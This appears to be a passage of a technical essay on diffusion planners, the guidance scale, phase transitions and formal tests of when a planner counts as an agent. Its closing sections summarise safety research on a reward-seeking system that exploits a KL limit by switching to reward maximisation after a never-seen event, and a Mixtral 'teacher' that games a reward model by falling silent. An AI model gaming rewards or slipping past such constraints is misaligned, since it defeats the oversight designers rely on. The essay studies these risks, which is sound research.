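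The particle becomes a planner if its drifting motion is the prior and the return is the time it spends between −1 and 1. If the drift and the noise variance are both 1 per unit time, solving for the tilted path gives a critical inverse temperature β of about 0.87. Below this value, a very long path spends a negligible share of its time in the interval, but just above it the share is 79 percent. This transition is exact only for infinitely long paths. It can occur because the further a path has drifted away, the less likely it is to come back.

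In *Dynamical Phase Transition in Brownian Motion via Sharp Large Deviations*, Budway, Sasada and Shkolnikov (2026) prove what happens when the path is required to spend a given share of its time in the interval, instead of β being set. If the required share is high enough, the path follows one modified random process throughout. If the share is lower but still unusual, the path follows a different modified process for part of the time and then behaves like the original drifting particle. In the example, a required share of 40 percent would keep the path near the interval for about half its duration. A planner with a comparable target could produce a plan that is steered toward reward for a while and then returns to the behavior in the recorded data.

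### A controller that delays its choice

Kappen works out a case where the change happens as time passes, while the weight on reward stays fixed. A particle moves at constant speed toward a wall with two narrow slits, at heights −1 and 1. Noise with variance ν per unit time deflects it up and down. A controller can also push it up or down at a rate u, with a penalty of ½Ru² per unit time, where R sets the size of the penalty. The particle has to pass through one of the slits.

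Let x be the particle's height and T the time left before it reaches the wall. Without control, its height at the wall would be Gaussian with mean x and variance νT, so its chance of meeting a slit is proportional to

exp(−(x − 1)²/(2νT)) + exp(−(x + 1)²/(2νT))

The lowest expected cost is −λ times the logarithm of this chance, with λ = νR. Apart from a constant, it is

C(x) = (R/T)·[x²/2 − νT·log(2·cosh(x/(νT)))]

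where cosh(y) is the average of exp(y) and exp(−y). Differentiating gives the best push,

u = (tanh(x/(νT)) − x)/T

The controller steers toward the height tanh(x/(νT)), which lies between −1 and 1. This is the average height of the two slits, weighted by the probability that the controlled particle ends up in each.

Near the middle, tanh(y) is approximately y, so the push is about x·(1/(νT) − 1)/T. It points toward the middle when T is greater than 1/ν and toward the nearer slit when T is less than 1/ν. For example, if ν = 1 and the particle is at height 0.5, the best push is −0.13, toward the middle, with 2 units of time left, and 0.52, toward the nearer slit, with 0.5 units left. Without noise, the controller would aim for the nearer slit from the start.

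The delay saves effort because, while there is plenty of time, noise alone is likely to carry the particle toward one slit or the other, and an early push might have to be undone. Kappen's drunken spider has the same reason to wait until it is closer to the lake to choose between the bridge and the detour.

The change occurs at νT = 1, so it depends on noise and time. The control weight R cancels out of the best push, so increasing R does not move the threshold. Kappen calls 1/(νT) an inverse temperature, but it is not the β of the tilted distribution. The change is also more gradual than the switch between two long routes. The height with the lowest expected cost is 0 while νT is at least 1. Below that, it splits into two, at ±0.53 when νT = 0.9 and ±0.96 when νT = 0.5. The push is a smooth function of x and T for any positive amount of noise.

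Kappen warns that in other problems, the best control may not switch just once from steering for the middle to steering for one target. It could switch back and forth as time runs out.

### Committing at a noise level

A planner can delay its choice in the same way while it denoises, because exact guidance uses the same kind of log-expectation as Kappen's controller. Suppose clean plans are −1 or 1 with equal prior probability, and the plan at 1 returns Δ more. With a noisy plan x = a·x₀ + σ·z, the log-density that an exactly guided sampler follows is

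−x²/(2σ²) + log cosh(a·x/σ² + βΔ/2) + constant

For β = 0, this has the same form as Kappen's cost with the sign reversed. The chance that the plan ends at 1 is

1/(1 + exp(−2a·x/σ² − βΔ))

At high noise, a/σ² is small, so the difference in return largely determines the odds. As the noise falls, the position x matters more, until the plan is effectively fixed on one side.

Raya and Ambrogioni (2023), in *Spontaneous Symmetry Breaking in Generative Diffusion Models*, analyze this example without guidance. While the noise is high, the sampler's average motion returns the plan to the midpoint between the two clean plans. With a² + σ² = 1, the midpoint becomes unstable once a exceeds about 0.64, and the plan moves toward one side. Random noise near that moment has the most influence on which side, because noise added much earlier has largely faded and noise added much later is too weak to move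 the plan to the other side. Physicists call this spontaneous symmetry breaking, and it also occurs when a cooling magnet settles on one direction although the laws of physics favor none.

The noise level depends on the sampler and on what counts as commitment. The value 0.64 applies to the standard stochastic sampler. The density of noisy plans splits into two peaks a little later, at a ≈ 0.71. With a deterministic sampler, the midpoint is unstable from the start, and the sign of the starting noise determines the result.

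This transition occurs as the noise level changes, and guidance makes it less abrupt, so raising β does not sharpen it. A difference in return acts like a magnetic field that favors one direction before the magnet cools. The most likely position then moves steadily toward the favored side instead of forking at the midpoint.

Trained image models show signs of the same transition. Raya and Ambrogioni skipped the early denoising steps, starting at lower and lower noise levels. Image quality stayed roughly constant up to a point and then fell sharply. They then sped up sampling by starting near that point, from a Gaussian fitted to the noisy data. With ten steps on small pictures of faces, this lowered a standard measure of image error from 26.79 to 11.05.

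*How Out-of-Equilibrium Phase Transitions can Seed Pattern Formation in Trained Diffusion Models* (Ambrogioni, 2026) extends the analysis to networks that use only a small neighborhood of each pixel. In these networks, the broadest patterns in an image become unstable first. Patterns become unstable one at a time in a finite image, and a continuous band of them becomes unstable together only in the limit of a very large image. Diffuser's network also works through local neighborhoods, along the plan's timesteps, so the overall route may settle before the individual movements, though nobody seems to have measured this in a planner.

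If the choice between routes happens in a narrow range of noise levels, guidance should matter most there. Ambrogioni found that a burst of guidance at the critical stage improved the match between image and label more than the same guidance at random times. *Feedback Guidance of Diffusion Models* (2025) adjusts the scale during sampling, giving the most guidance to samples that are far from the intended mode when the choice is close. A constant s applies the same guidance scale at every stage, so two planners with the same s can choose differently if one takes more of its denoising steps in the range where the route is still undecided.

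### What changes in high dimensions

Commitment is gradual with one coordinate. Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance* that it becomes sharp when the clusters differ in many coordinates. They study two equally common Gaussian clusters in d dimensions, centered at a distance √d from the origin, with a fixed variance in every direction. As d grows, the clusters move apart relative to their width, and a sample commits to one of them at a ≈ 1/√d. For d = 200, this happens at a ≈ 0.07, when the sample is still almost pure noise.

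Classifier-free guidance acts only before the sample commits to a cluster. It pushes the sample toward the requested cluster, most strongly when the sample is on the wrong side. After commitment, the conditional and unconditional scores are equal, so the guidance term is zero at any scale. The remaining denoising steps correct any overshoot from the earlier push. In the limit of infinite d, the finished samples follow the plain conditional distribution at every scale of 1 or more.

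The tilted distribution also gives this result, because a sample from well-separated clusters either certainly has the requested label or cannot have it. High dimension therefore removes some of the distortion that Chidambaram and colleagues, and Bradley and Nakkiran, found with one coordinate. In simulations with s = 16, the mean of the guided samples clearly overshot when d = 2 but hardly at all when d = 200. Pavasovic and colleagues find that the relative overshoot for finite d is of order 1/√d.

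This transition occurs as the noise level changes, and it is sharp only in the limit of infinite dimension d. Neither the noise level nor the dimension makes the final distribution jump as the guidance scale s increases. The scale has less effect as d grows.

How much this helps a planner depends on how its plans differ. A plan with 32 moments and 14 numbers per moment has 448 dimensions, but two plans through different corridors may have nearly the same velocities and motor forces and differ mainly in position. The distance between clusters relative to their width matters more than the number of dimensions. A single action has only a few numbers, so the low-dimensional distortions should persist there. This may partly explain why the scale mattered in Frans and colleagues' experiments with a yes-or-no label.

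Ventura, Achilli and colleagues (2026) find in *Emergence of Distortions in High-Dimensional Guided Diffusion Models* that the result also depends on the number of classes. They place M cluster centers at random in d dimensions, with M = exp(bd). (They write β for b, but it is unrelated to inverse temperature.) At high noise, all the classes influence the guidance. Below a critical noise level, only the requested class does, and sampling proceeds as if there were no guidance. If M grows more slowly than exponentially in d, this switch happens early enough for the later steps to remove all distortion. If M grows exponentially, the switch happens too late for a full correction, or never happens.

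Their formulas imply that, for clusters with variance 0.5, an unguided sampler never separates the classes once M exceeds about exp(0.55d). That is about 240 classes in ten dimensions, although the theory is exact only for large d. Increasing s generally raises the critical noise level. Distortion therefore grows with s at first but can shrink again at very high scales, because more of the denoising then happens after the transition.

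Ventura and colleagues also point out that an unguided sample has to fall into one of many clusters. With guidance toward one class, the landscape that the sampler follows has a single low point at every noise level, so this split between clusters never occurs. The guided transition instead changes how strongly the other classes distort the result.

A label such as "return of 0.8" belongs to a continuous range, where neighboring classes always overlap. For Gaussian data with a continuous label, Ventura and colleagues prove that guidance scales s above 1 exaggerate the mean and reduce the variance in any number of dimensions. In their formulas, both effects grow smoothly with s, without a critical scale. The Decision Diffuser's return label is also continuous, so high dimension alone probably does not prevent this distortion.

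### Thresholds in the guidance scale itself

Behavior does sometimes jump at a critical value of s, but the sampler causes the jump. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* (2024) considers three equal clusters on a line and guides samples toward the middle one. With a deterministic sampler that takes finite steps, samples gather around the middle cluster at low scales but split into two groups above a certain scale. The likely cause is overshooting, where a strong push toward the center carries a sample past it in one step and the next step pushes it back too far. With only 20 denoising steps, a planner like Diffuser could be prone to the same problem.

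Another threshold depends on what the network predicts. *Not All Prediction Targets Keep Training-Free Diffusion Guidance on the Manifold* (2026) estimates the largest scale at which guided samples stay close to realistic data by comparing the size of the guidance push with the score's pull back toward the data. The estimated limit is about 20 times higher for a network that predicts the clean sample than for one that predicts the noise. The paper's image experiments used a scale of 8 for the clean-sample models and 0.5 for the noise models, a ratio of 16, though the models also differed in other ways. The argument compares orders of magnitude, so the limit is approximate, and it does not show that samples fail all at once when s crosses that limit.

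With exact scores and fine steps, the final distribution can vary continuously with the guidance scale even when guidance distorts it badly. For example, the exact formula described earlier, which Pfrommer and colleagues found for several clusters sharing a label, is continuous at every positive scale.

If a planner's behavior changes abruptly with s, a designer can test for the cause. If the threshold moves when the planner takes more and smaller denoising steps, the cause is probably the sampler. If the change becomes steeper in proportion to the length of the plan, the cause is more likely a switch between routes.

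In the two-route example with N = 100, the planner's choice of route jumps at β = 2, but return influences the odds in the same way on both sides of the jump. Raising β by 0.1 multiplies the odds of the better route by exp(2.5), or about 12, whether β is below or above 2. At β = 1.8, the tilt has already multiplied the prior odds by exp(45), but the planner still almost always takes the usual route. A claim that the planner also becomes a different kind of system at β = 2, such as an agent, needs a separate argument.

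## Does any value of the scale mark the start of agency?

The answer depends on the test of agency. Researchers have proposed several tests, which put the start of agency for the same planner at zero, just above zero, at a value that depends on how many plans an observer has seen, or nowhere on the scale. Unless stated otherwise, the worked cases below assume an ideal sampler, so that β describes the planner exactly.

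### Predicting a planner from a goal

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that attributing a goal to a system makes sense when it helps to predict what the system will do. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, turn this idea into a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. They compare a policy π with a family of model policies π_b, each of which is the most random policy that achieves a certain average utility. In an ordinary decision process, π_b is Levine's soft-optimal policy with a uniform prior. The number b describes how competently the model pursues the goal: it acts at random at b = 0, seeks the goal when b is positive and avoids it when b is negative. (MacDermott and colleagues write β for b.) The score is

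MEG(π) = max over b of E_π[Σ (log π_b(action | state) − log(1/number of actions))]

where the sum runs over the decisions. It is the number of nats by which the best of these models predicts the behavior better than random guessing does.

In one example, a mouse sees a piece of cheese on its left or right and moves toward it or away from it. The utility is 1 if it gets the cheese and −1 if it doesn't. For a mouse that goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, the best-fitting model has b = 0.69, and its average log-probability is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

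If the mouse is a planner whose return is the utility, guidance multiplies the prior odds of going toward the cheese by exp(2β). The table gives the score for three priors, under which the mouse goes toward the cheese 80, 50 and 20 percent of the time.

| β | Cheese-seeking prior | Indifferent prior | Cheese-avoiding prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.19 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 0 |
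| 1 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

With the cheese-seeking prior, the planner already scores 0.19 under pure imitation. It scores the same with the cheese-avoiding prior, because a mouse that reliably avoids cheese is as predictable as one that reliably seeks it. Increasing guidance first cancels the avoidance, so the score falls to zero at β ≈ 0.69 and then rises again.

The best-fitting b is β + 0.69 for the first prior, β for the second and β − 0.69 for the third. Someone who sees only the behavior therefore cannot tell an unguided planner with cheese-seeking demonstrators from a planner with indifferent demonstrators and guidance at β = 0.69. The score measures the planner's behavior, regardless of whether it came from the demonstrators or the guidance.

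MacDermott and colleagues also mention a signed version of the score, which is negative when a policy does worse than random. Under that version, the third planner starts at −0.19 and its score never falls as β rises. The same holds more generally in the ideal case. MacDermott and colleagues show that the predictive accuracy is zero at b = 0 and that its derivative with respect to b is the policy's average utility minus the model's. For a known utility, the score therefore depends on the policy only through its average utility, so the signed score rises whenever a higher β raises the return. With a real sampler, return often peaks at some scale and then drops, and the score would drop with it.

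Random outcomes can even reverse the sign of the score. In the earlier choice between a safe action and a risky one, a planner that tilts whole trajectories takes the risky action 98 percent of the time at β = 2 and gets a lower average return than random choice would. Its score for average return is 0.58 without the sign and −0.58 with it. The same behavior scores +0.58 for the goal of winning the prize of 4. Strong guidance has made the planner's behavior very predictable from the goal of winning the prize, but its designer intended it to pursue average return.

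MEG has a clear advantage over β as a measure of degree, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves MEG unchanged. But it has no natural cutoff either. If agency began at 0.5 nats, a planner that is indifferent without guidance and makes one choice worth ±1 would reach the cutoff at β ≈ 1.49. If it made 32 such choices independently, it would need only β ≈ 0.18, because the evidence adds up over decisions.

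Task difficulty also matters. MacDermott and colleagues tested a grid world where wind can blow the robot off course toward a cliff. The best policy for reaching a single goal square scored 37.8, while the best policy for reaching a goal region of four squares scored 18.9, because an easier goal leaves more ways to succeed by accident. When the program searched for the utility function that best explained each policy, both scores were close to 35, because the second policy still headed for the nearest goal squares.

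That search also has to exclude some goals, because any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for the goal of taking exactly the actions it takes. The observer therefore has to decide which outcomes could count as goals. MacDermott and colleagues treat the score as evidence of goal-directedness with respect to the chosen variables, and a low score may only mean that the observer measured the wrong ones.

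### How many plans would convince an observer?

Orseau, McGregor McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of the same behavior. A "device" maps inputs to outputs directly, while an "agent" chooses outputs that serve a goal. An observer assigns a probability to the observed behavior under each explanation and applies Bayes' rule. Starting from even odds,

P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) / (P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device))

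The test used an object moving through a grid with four colored balloons as possible goals. Running in circles for 25 steps favored the device explanation by 19.5 nats, or odds of about 300 million to 1. Heading straight for a balloon favored the agent explanation by 6.9 nats, or about 950 to 1. The object also counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon only 36 steps away, because a simple reactive rule would rarely have reached it at all. Neither explanation fit random movement well, but the device explanation fit slightly better.

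For a guided planner, the obvious choice is to model the device as the prior p and the agent as q_β. If the planner samples from q_β, each plan adds an average of KL(q_β‖p) to the log-odds of agency. The table applies this to the three-plan example, for an observer who starts at 1,000 to 1 against agency and knows p, J and β.

| β | Evidence per plan (nats) | Plans needed to reach even odds |
|---|---|---|
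| 0.1 | 0.0006 | about 11,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.021 | about 320 |
| 1 | 0.12 | about 56 |
| 2 | 0.92 | about 8 |
| 4 | 3.67 | about 2 |

The crossing point depends as much on this observer's data and initial doubt as on the planner. It is about β = 2 with 8 plans and slightly above β = 1 with 50. With enough plans, the observer would detect guidance at any β above zero.

The comparison also gives a very different result from MEG. At β ≈ 2.25, five or six plans are enough to convince the skeptic, but MEG for return is zero because the average return is exactly 1, the same as for a random choice among the three plans. The results differ because MEG measures behavior against random choice, while the Bayesian observer in this example measures it against the recorded habits. If MEG used the prior as its baseline, it would equal KL(q_β‖p), which is zero at β = 0 and then rises. That version would support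 placing the start of agency at β = 0, but only by ignoring any goals the demonstrators had.

The classification therefore depends heavily on what the observer counts as a device. If p comes from people who were heading for a balloon, an observer who compares it only with simple reactive rules may well classify the unguided planner as an agent. If the observer instead allows any table of plan frequencies as a device, the agent explanation would have almost no advantage, because such a table can reproduce q_β at every β and its few entries can be learned from little data.

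Orseau and colleagues discuss a similar borderline case, the thermostat, which can be described equally briefly as a reactive rule or as something that keeps a room near a set temperature. They contrast it with the policy network of the Go program AlphaGo, which plays well without any search. For that network, "it wants to win" is a far shorter description than a list of its weights. A diffusion planner for a complicated robot is closer to the Go network, because no one could write down a frequency table for all its plans.

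McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in principle. They prove that a policy is deterministic if and only if it is the unique best policy for some goal in some environment. If agency meant being uniquely optimal in this sense, a planner that chooses at random between plans would not count as an agent at any finite β. It would count as one only in the limit as β goes to infinity, where it always picks the same best plan. But a machine that ignores its inputs and repeats one action would also count as an agent.

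Their result changes when only some policies are available, because a random policy can then be uniquely optimal. The tilted distribution fits this pattern because it is the unique optimum within its KL budget at every β. At β = 0, that optimum is pure imitation. On this reading, the planner optimizes something at every setting of the scale, so we cannot use optimality to distinguish between settings.

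### What if the reward changed?

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would choose its actions differently if those actions had different effects. For example, a firm would change its prices if it knew that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock of exactly the right size may block a pipe perfectly, but it isn't pursuing anything and would not change size if the pipe were wider. The paper uses the rock to argue that observed behavior is not enough to identify an agent.

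They raise two objections to the method of Orseau and colleagues. First, comparing descriptions reveals little when a system makes only one simple choice, because every policy is already short to describe. Second, the method uses only a system's behavior, so it could classify the rock as an agent. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG has a similar limitation, because a goal that predicts behavior well in one setting may stop predicting it when the setting changes.

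The new test distinguishes a response to reward from a habit copied from the demonstrators, which MEG could not do. Suppose we reverse the mouse's reward, making cheese worth −1 and its absence 1, and update the planner's return model to match. With the cheese-seeking prior, the planner at β = 0 still goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, but at β = 1 the rate falls from 97 percent to 35 percent.

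The best argument for a threshold just above zero is that the return model has no influence on the planner at β = 0 and some influence at any positive β. The formal procedure of Kenton and colleagues tests only whether the distribution of behavior changes, so a tiny change is enough. At β = 0.01, reversing the reward changes the mouse's choice probability from 80.3 to 79.7 percent. The effect exists, although an experimenter who began at odds of 1,000 to 1 against any effect would need to watch about 54,000 choices to reach even odds.

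However, the threshold depends on how the change reaches the planner. If the reward changes in the world and no one updates the return model, the planner behaves as before, no matter how large β is. Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about a frozen policy from reinforcement learning, and about a thermostat whose heater someone has replaced with a cooler. Neither adapts, so neither is an agent by itself. But the designers would have built a different thermostat if it were meant to control a cooler, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy. Each therefore counts as an agent when taken together with the process that created it.

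For a diffusion planner, there are at least three versions of this process:

| What changes when the reward changes | Behavior adapts at β = 0? | Behavior adapts at β > 0? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because both networks are frozen | No | No |
| Only the return model | No | Yes |
| The return model and the recordings, because informed demonstrators act differently | Yes | Yes |

Agency starts just above zero only in the middle row. In the last row, the planner learns the demonstrators' response to reward from its training data, so the imitator also adapts.

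Two of the examples from Kenton and colleagues clarify the role of the return model. In an actor-critic system, a common design in reinforcement learning, the critic predicts reward and the actor chooses actions based on those predictions. Because the actor responds only to the critic, an analyst who doesn't count the critic as an agent could wrongly conclude that the system isn't trying to affect the world, when the actor and critic together clearly are. A diffusion planner divides the work in much the same way, with the sampler as the actor and the return model as the critic.

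The other example is a program that recommends content to maximize the clicks predicted by a model of the user. If the model learned from past users, a change in how people respond to recommendations would change the model and then the recommendations. Some researchers had considered this design safe because the program never optimizes the user's actual behavior, but such a model would still link behavior to recommendations indirectly. A return predictor trained on recordings creates the same kind of link, because real rewards affect the data, which affects the predicted returns and then the plans.

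A planner can also pass the test without guidance. In Diffuser's maze tasks, moving the goal changes the route even though no guidance is used. A planner that generates unguided plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted return also responds to changes in the return model, even at a scale of zero.

MacDermott and colleagues object that the test is binary and depends on how the analyst draws the causal diagram. The analyst must label some variables as "mechanisms", which set the rules that the other variables follow. The same mouse counts as an agent only if the diagram includes these labels. They suggest combining the two approaches by computing their own score while an experimenter changes the environment, which would give a graded measure of adaptation.

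### Choosing the frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such disagreements are unavoidable. They define an agent as a system that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. Whether a system meets each of these four conditions depends on a prior choice, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For example, even a broken thermostat that always outputs 20 degrees could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20 degrees. An observer needs a principle from outside the thermostat to rule that goal out as meaningless.

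Moving the system's boundary can by itself change whether a diffusion planner counts as an agent. If the boundary encloses only the diffusion model, guidance acts on the system from outside. If it also encloses the return model, guidance is part of how the system chooses. If it extends to the training process and the demonstrators, the unguided imitator can adapt too.

The planner's boundary may include the random number generator. If it does, the planner is deterministic at every scale, and by the theorem of McGregor and colleagues it is uniquely optimal for some goal, even at β = 0. If the random numbers come from outside, the planner is not uniquely optimal at any finite β where its actions remain random.

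The threshold depends just as much on what counts as adaptation. In the three-plan example, the threshold is just above zero if any change in the probabilities counts. It rises to β ≈ 2.25, where plan C overtakes plan A, if the return model must change the planner's most common plan.

Some verdicts are still better than others. Velocity also depends on a frame of reference, and people measure it usefully once they agree on one. For a designer who wants to know whether the planner will pursue a new reward, the relevant frame is that of Kenton and colleagues, with a boundary that matches what the designer will retrain. Abel and colleagues suggest predictive power as one principle for choosing a frame, but they leave the choice open. Their argument is also philosophical so far, with no mathematical definition of a frame and no formal proof that agency depends on one.

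### Properties that the scale leaves unchanged

All of these tests treat agency as something that guidance could supply. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes agency as a matter of degree that depends on goal-directedness, intelligence, and affordances, meaning the range of actions available to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is fully conscious but almost completely paralyzed, may be highly intelligent and have clear goals but almost no way to act on them.

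The guidance scale β directly affects only goal-directedness. A planner's affordances depend on its motors and on which plans its prior allows, and its intelligence depends on how well its networks model the world and how far ahead it plans. A robot that can only open and close a gripper remains limited at any β, while a planner with a long horizon, an accurate model and access to many machines could have far larger effects even at a low β. If agency combines goal-directedness, affordances and intelligence, no single value of β can mark where it starts, because planners with the same β can differ widely in the other two.

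López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, do argue for thresholds, but of another kind. They distinguish four conditions:

- autonomy, in which a system regenerates the structures that keep it going
- goal-directedness, in which it steers toward states that keep it viable
- agency, in which it uses expectations that it produces and maintains itself to change how it interacts with its surroundings
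- open-endedness, in which it can change the set of possibilities open to it

These conditions form a partial order, so two systems may meet different conditions without either ranking higher. López-Díaz and Gershenson propose a profile of measurements and reject a single agency score.

A diffusion planner would fail these tests at every guidance scale, because raising β only makes it pursue an assigned goal more strongly. Under these tests, a system with "external goal assignment" falls short of goal-directedness, and a planner's designer chooses its reward. The tests also exclude systems that only use feedback to regulate themselves within variables that someone else has fixed. A planner does form expectations, since each plan describes a possible future, but its designers supplied the model that produces them.

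That conclusion only partly applies here, because the theory is about biological agency and machines are side cases. A robot that pursues someone else's goal can still cause harm, and a designer may care more about that than about where the goal came from. The proposed measurements are also preliminary, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe them as a research program still to be carried out in experiments.

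In practice, a threshold may be a decision about when to take precautions. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria and benchmarks, describes such a test by Chiappetta and Mahari. The test scores five aspects of intentional behavior (purpose, foresight, volition, temporal commitment and coherence) and uses the levels as thresholds for managing risk. The levels for purpose range from purely reactive behavior to self-directed agency that persists across contexts. A planner with a fixed reward could rise above the lowest level as guidance makes its goal more stable, but more guidance would not make it self-directed.

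### Does a low scale make a planner a tool?

Keeping the scale low for safety does not ensure that a planner is a mere tool, even if it stays close to its data. If the demonstrators pursued a goal, an unguided planner inherits behavior that serves it, as the mouse example showed. Bengio and colleagues warn that a system trained to imitate people may take on human goals and a drive for self-preservation along with human skills. It could also surpass the people it imitates, because many copies of a program can run at once.

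They also point out that a system that only makes predictions becomes an agent if someone repeatedly asks it what to do to achieve a goal, acts on the answers and feeds back the results. A diffusion planner that replans after every action works much the same way. Even with the scale at zero, it acts on its predictions of what a demonstrator would do.

Inherited goals are at least familiar, and a designer can inspect the recordings and remove the worst ones. This is reassuring when the data is narrow, since recordings of robots walking across a room contain little that could become dangerous. But inspecting the recordings reveals little about what the planner will do in situations they do not cover.

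*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies exactly this case, in which a reward-seeking system has a limit on its KL divergence from a base model that has learned to predict people the designers trust. Staying close to the base model may not make the system behave like those people.

Suppose that the demonstrators never drive through a red light, but the model gives this a probability of one in a thousand. The divergence of the demonstrators from the model is only 0.001 nats, so the model fits them well. A planner that copies the model exactly has zero divergence from the model, but its divergence from the demonstrators is infinite because it sometimes runs red lights and they never do. Small divergences of the planner and the demonstrators from the model therefore do not limit the planner's divergence from the demonstrators.

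Their main theorem shows how a reward-seeking system could exploit this uncertainty. The base model is an ideal Bayesian predictor that considers every computable explanation of the demonstrators' behavior and gives more weight to shorter programs. Any explanation that fits the data can be extended with the instruction "after event E, do whatever earns nearly the most reward". If E has never happened, the extended program fits the data equally well and gets less weight only because it is longer. If the instruction adds 30 bits, the predictor must give such programs a share of at least about one in a billion (2⁻³⁰).

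A system that switches to near-optimal reward-seeking after E therefore incurs a total penalty of at most about 21 nats over its whole lifetime. This limit does not depend on how safely the demonstrators behaved. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have never happened, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extraordinarily slowly. They compare it to self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

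Another experiment used the language model Mixtral. One copy played a teacher and received reward when the student, played by the unmodified model, replied with positive sentiment. The teacher had a total KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for a conversation of 256 tokens (pieces of text). With 20 nats, it learned to stay silent. The student then stayed silent too, and the reward model scored the empty reply as neutral, a safe result for the teacher. Most of the KL divergence came at the beginning, when the teacher switched to silence, and staying silent afterward added little.

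With 10 nats, the teacher used the same strategy only some of the time. Another language model compared transcripts and preferred the unmodified teacher to the 10-nat version 85 percent of the time and to the 20-nat version 89 percent of the time. A budget of 10 nats is enough to make a behavior certain even if the base model shows it only once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent in this way even that often. Silence was at least as common in longer conversations with the same total budget, so a low divergence per step did not reduce it.

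Cohen and colleagues acknowledge most of the theory's limits. No real network is an ideal Bayesian predictor. The experiment confirms that a system can redirect a predictive model toward simple behavior with little KL divergence, but not that the behavior with the highest reward is usually simple. They also don't conclude that KL is the wrong penalty. If the designer instead limited total variation, the largest change in any event's probability, only reward-maximizing actions could gain probability, even with a perfect model of the demonstrators. A finite KL divergence at least ensures that events with zero probability under the predictive model stay at zero.

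A low β also gives some protection that a KL budget does not. The theorem shows that a bad policy exists within the budget, but a planner that samples from q_β favors that policy only if the extra return, scaled by β, outweighs how unlikely the policy is under the unguided model. Suppose switching to an unwanted behavior lowers a plan's log-probability under that model by 10 nats once, then earns 0.25 more reward at every step. The switch becomes more likely than not when β times the total gain exceeds 10, which takes 40 steps at β = 1 and 400 steps at β = 0.1. With a 32-step plan and no estimate of later rewards, a planner would make the switch in about 12 percent of its plans at β = 1 and almost never at β = 0.1. Low guidance is therefore a safeguard over short horizons, but it weakens as the horizon grows. Bengio and colleagues likewise list short planning horizons, narrow knowledge and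 a limited range of actions among the ways to reduce the risks of agency.

It is unknown whether a diffusion prior leaves the same openings as a Bayesian predictor. Diffuser produced V-shaped paths after training only on straight ones, so it gives some probability to behavior that was not in its training data. That flexibility is useful in a maze, but it also means that a plan can be close to the prior without being close to what the demonstrators did.

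Cohen and colleagues propose changing the prior rather than the scale. Their "pessimistic" imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the demonstrators and gives each action the lowest probability that any model in the set assigns it. These probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. If the set contains the true model, any policy within a given KL budget of this imitator is also within that budget of the demonstrators. In the driving example, one plausible model that gives running red lights zero probability would rule it out at every β.

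No one yet knows how to compute this imitator efficiently. A group of separately trained models could approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues hesitate to rely on such a group where mistakes could be catastrophic, since all the models might miss the same possibility. The system would also sometimes stop and wait for help, although in theory less often as it learns.
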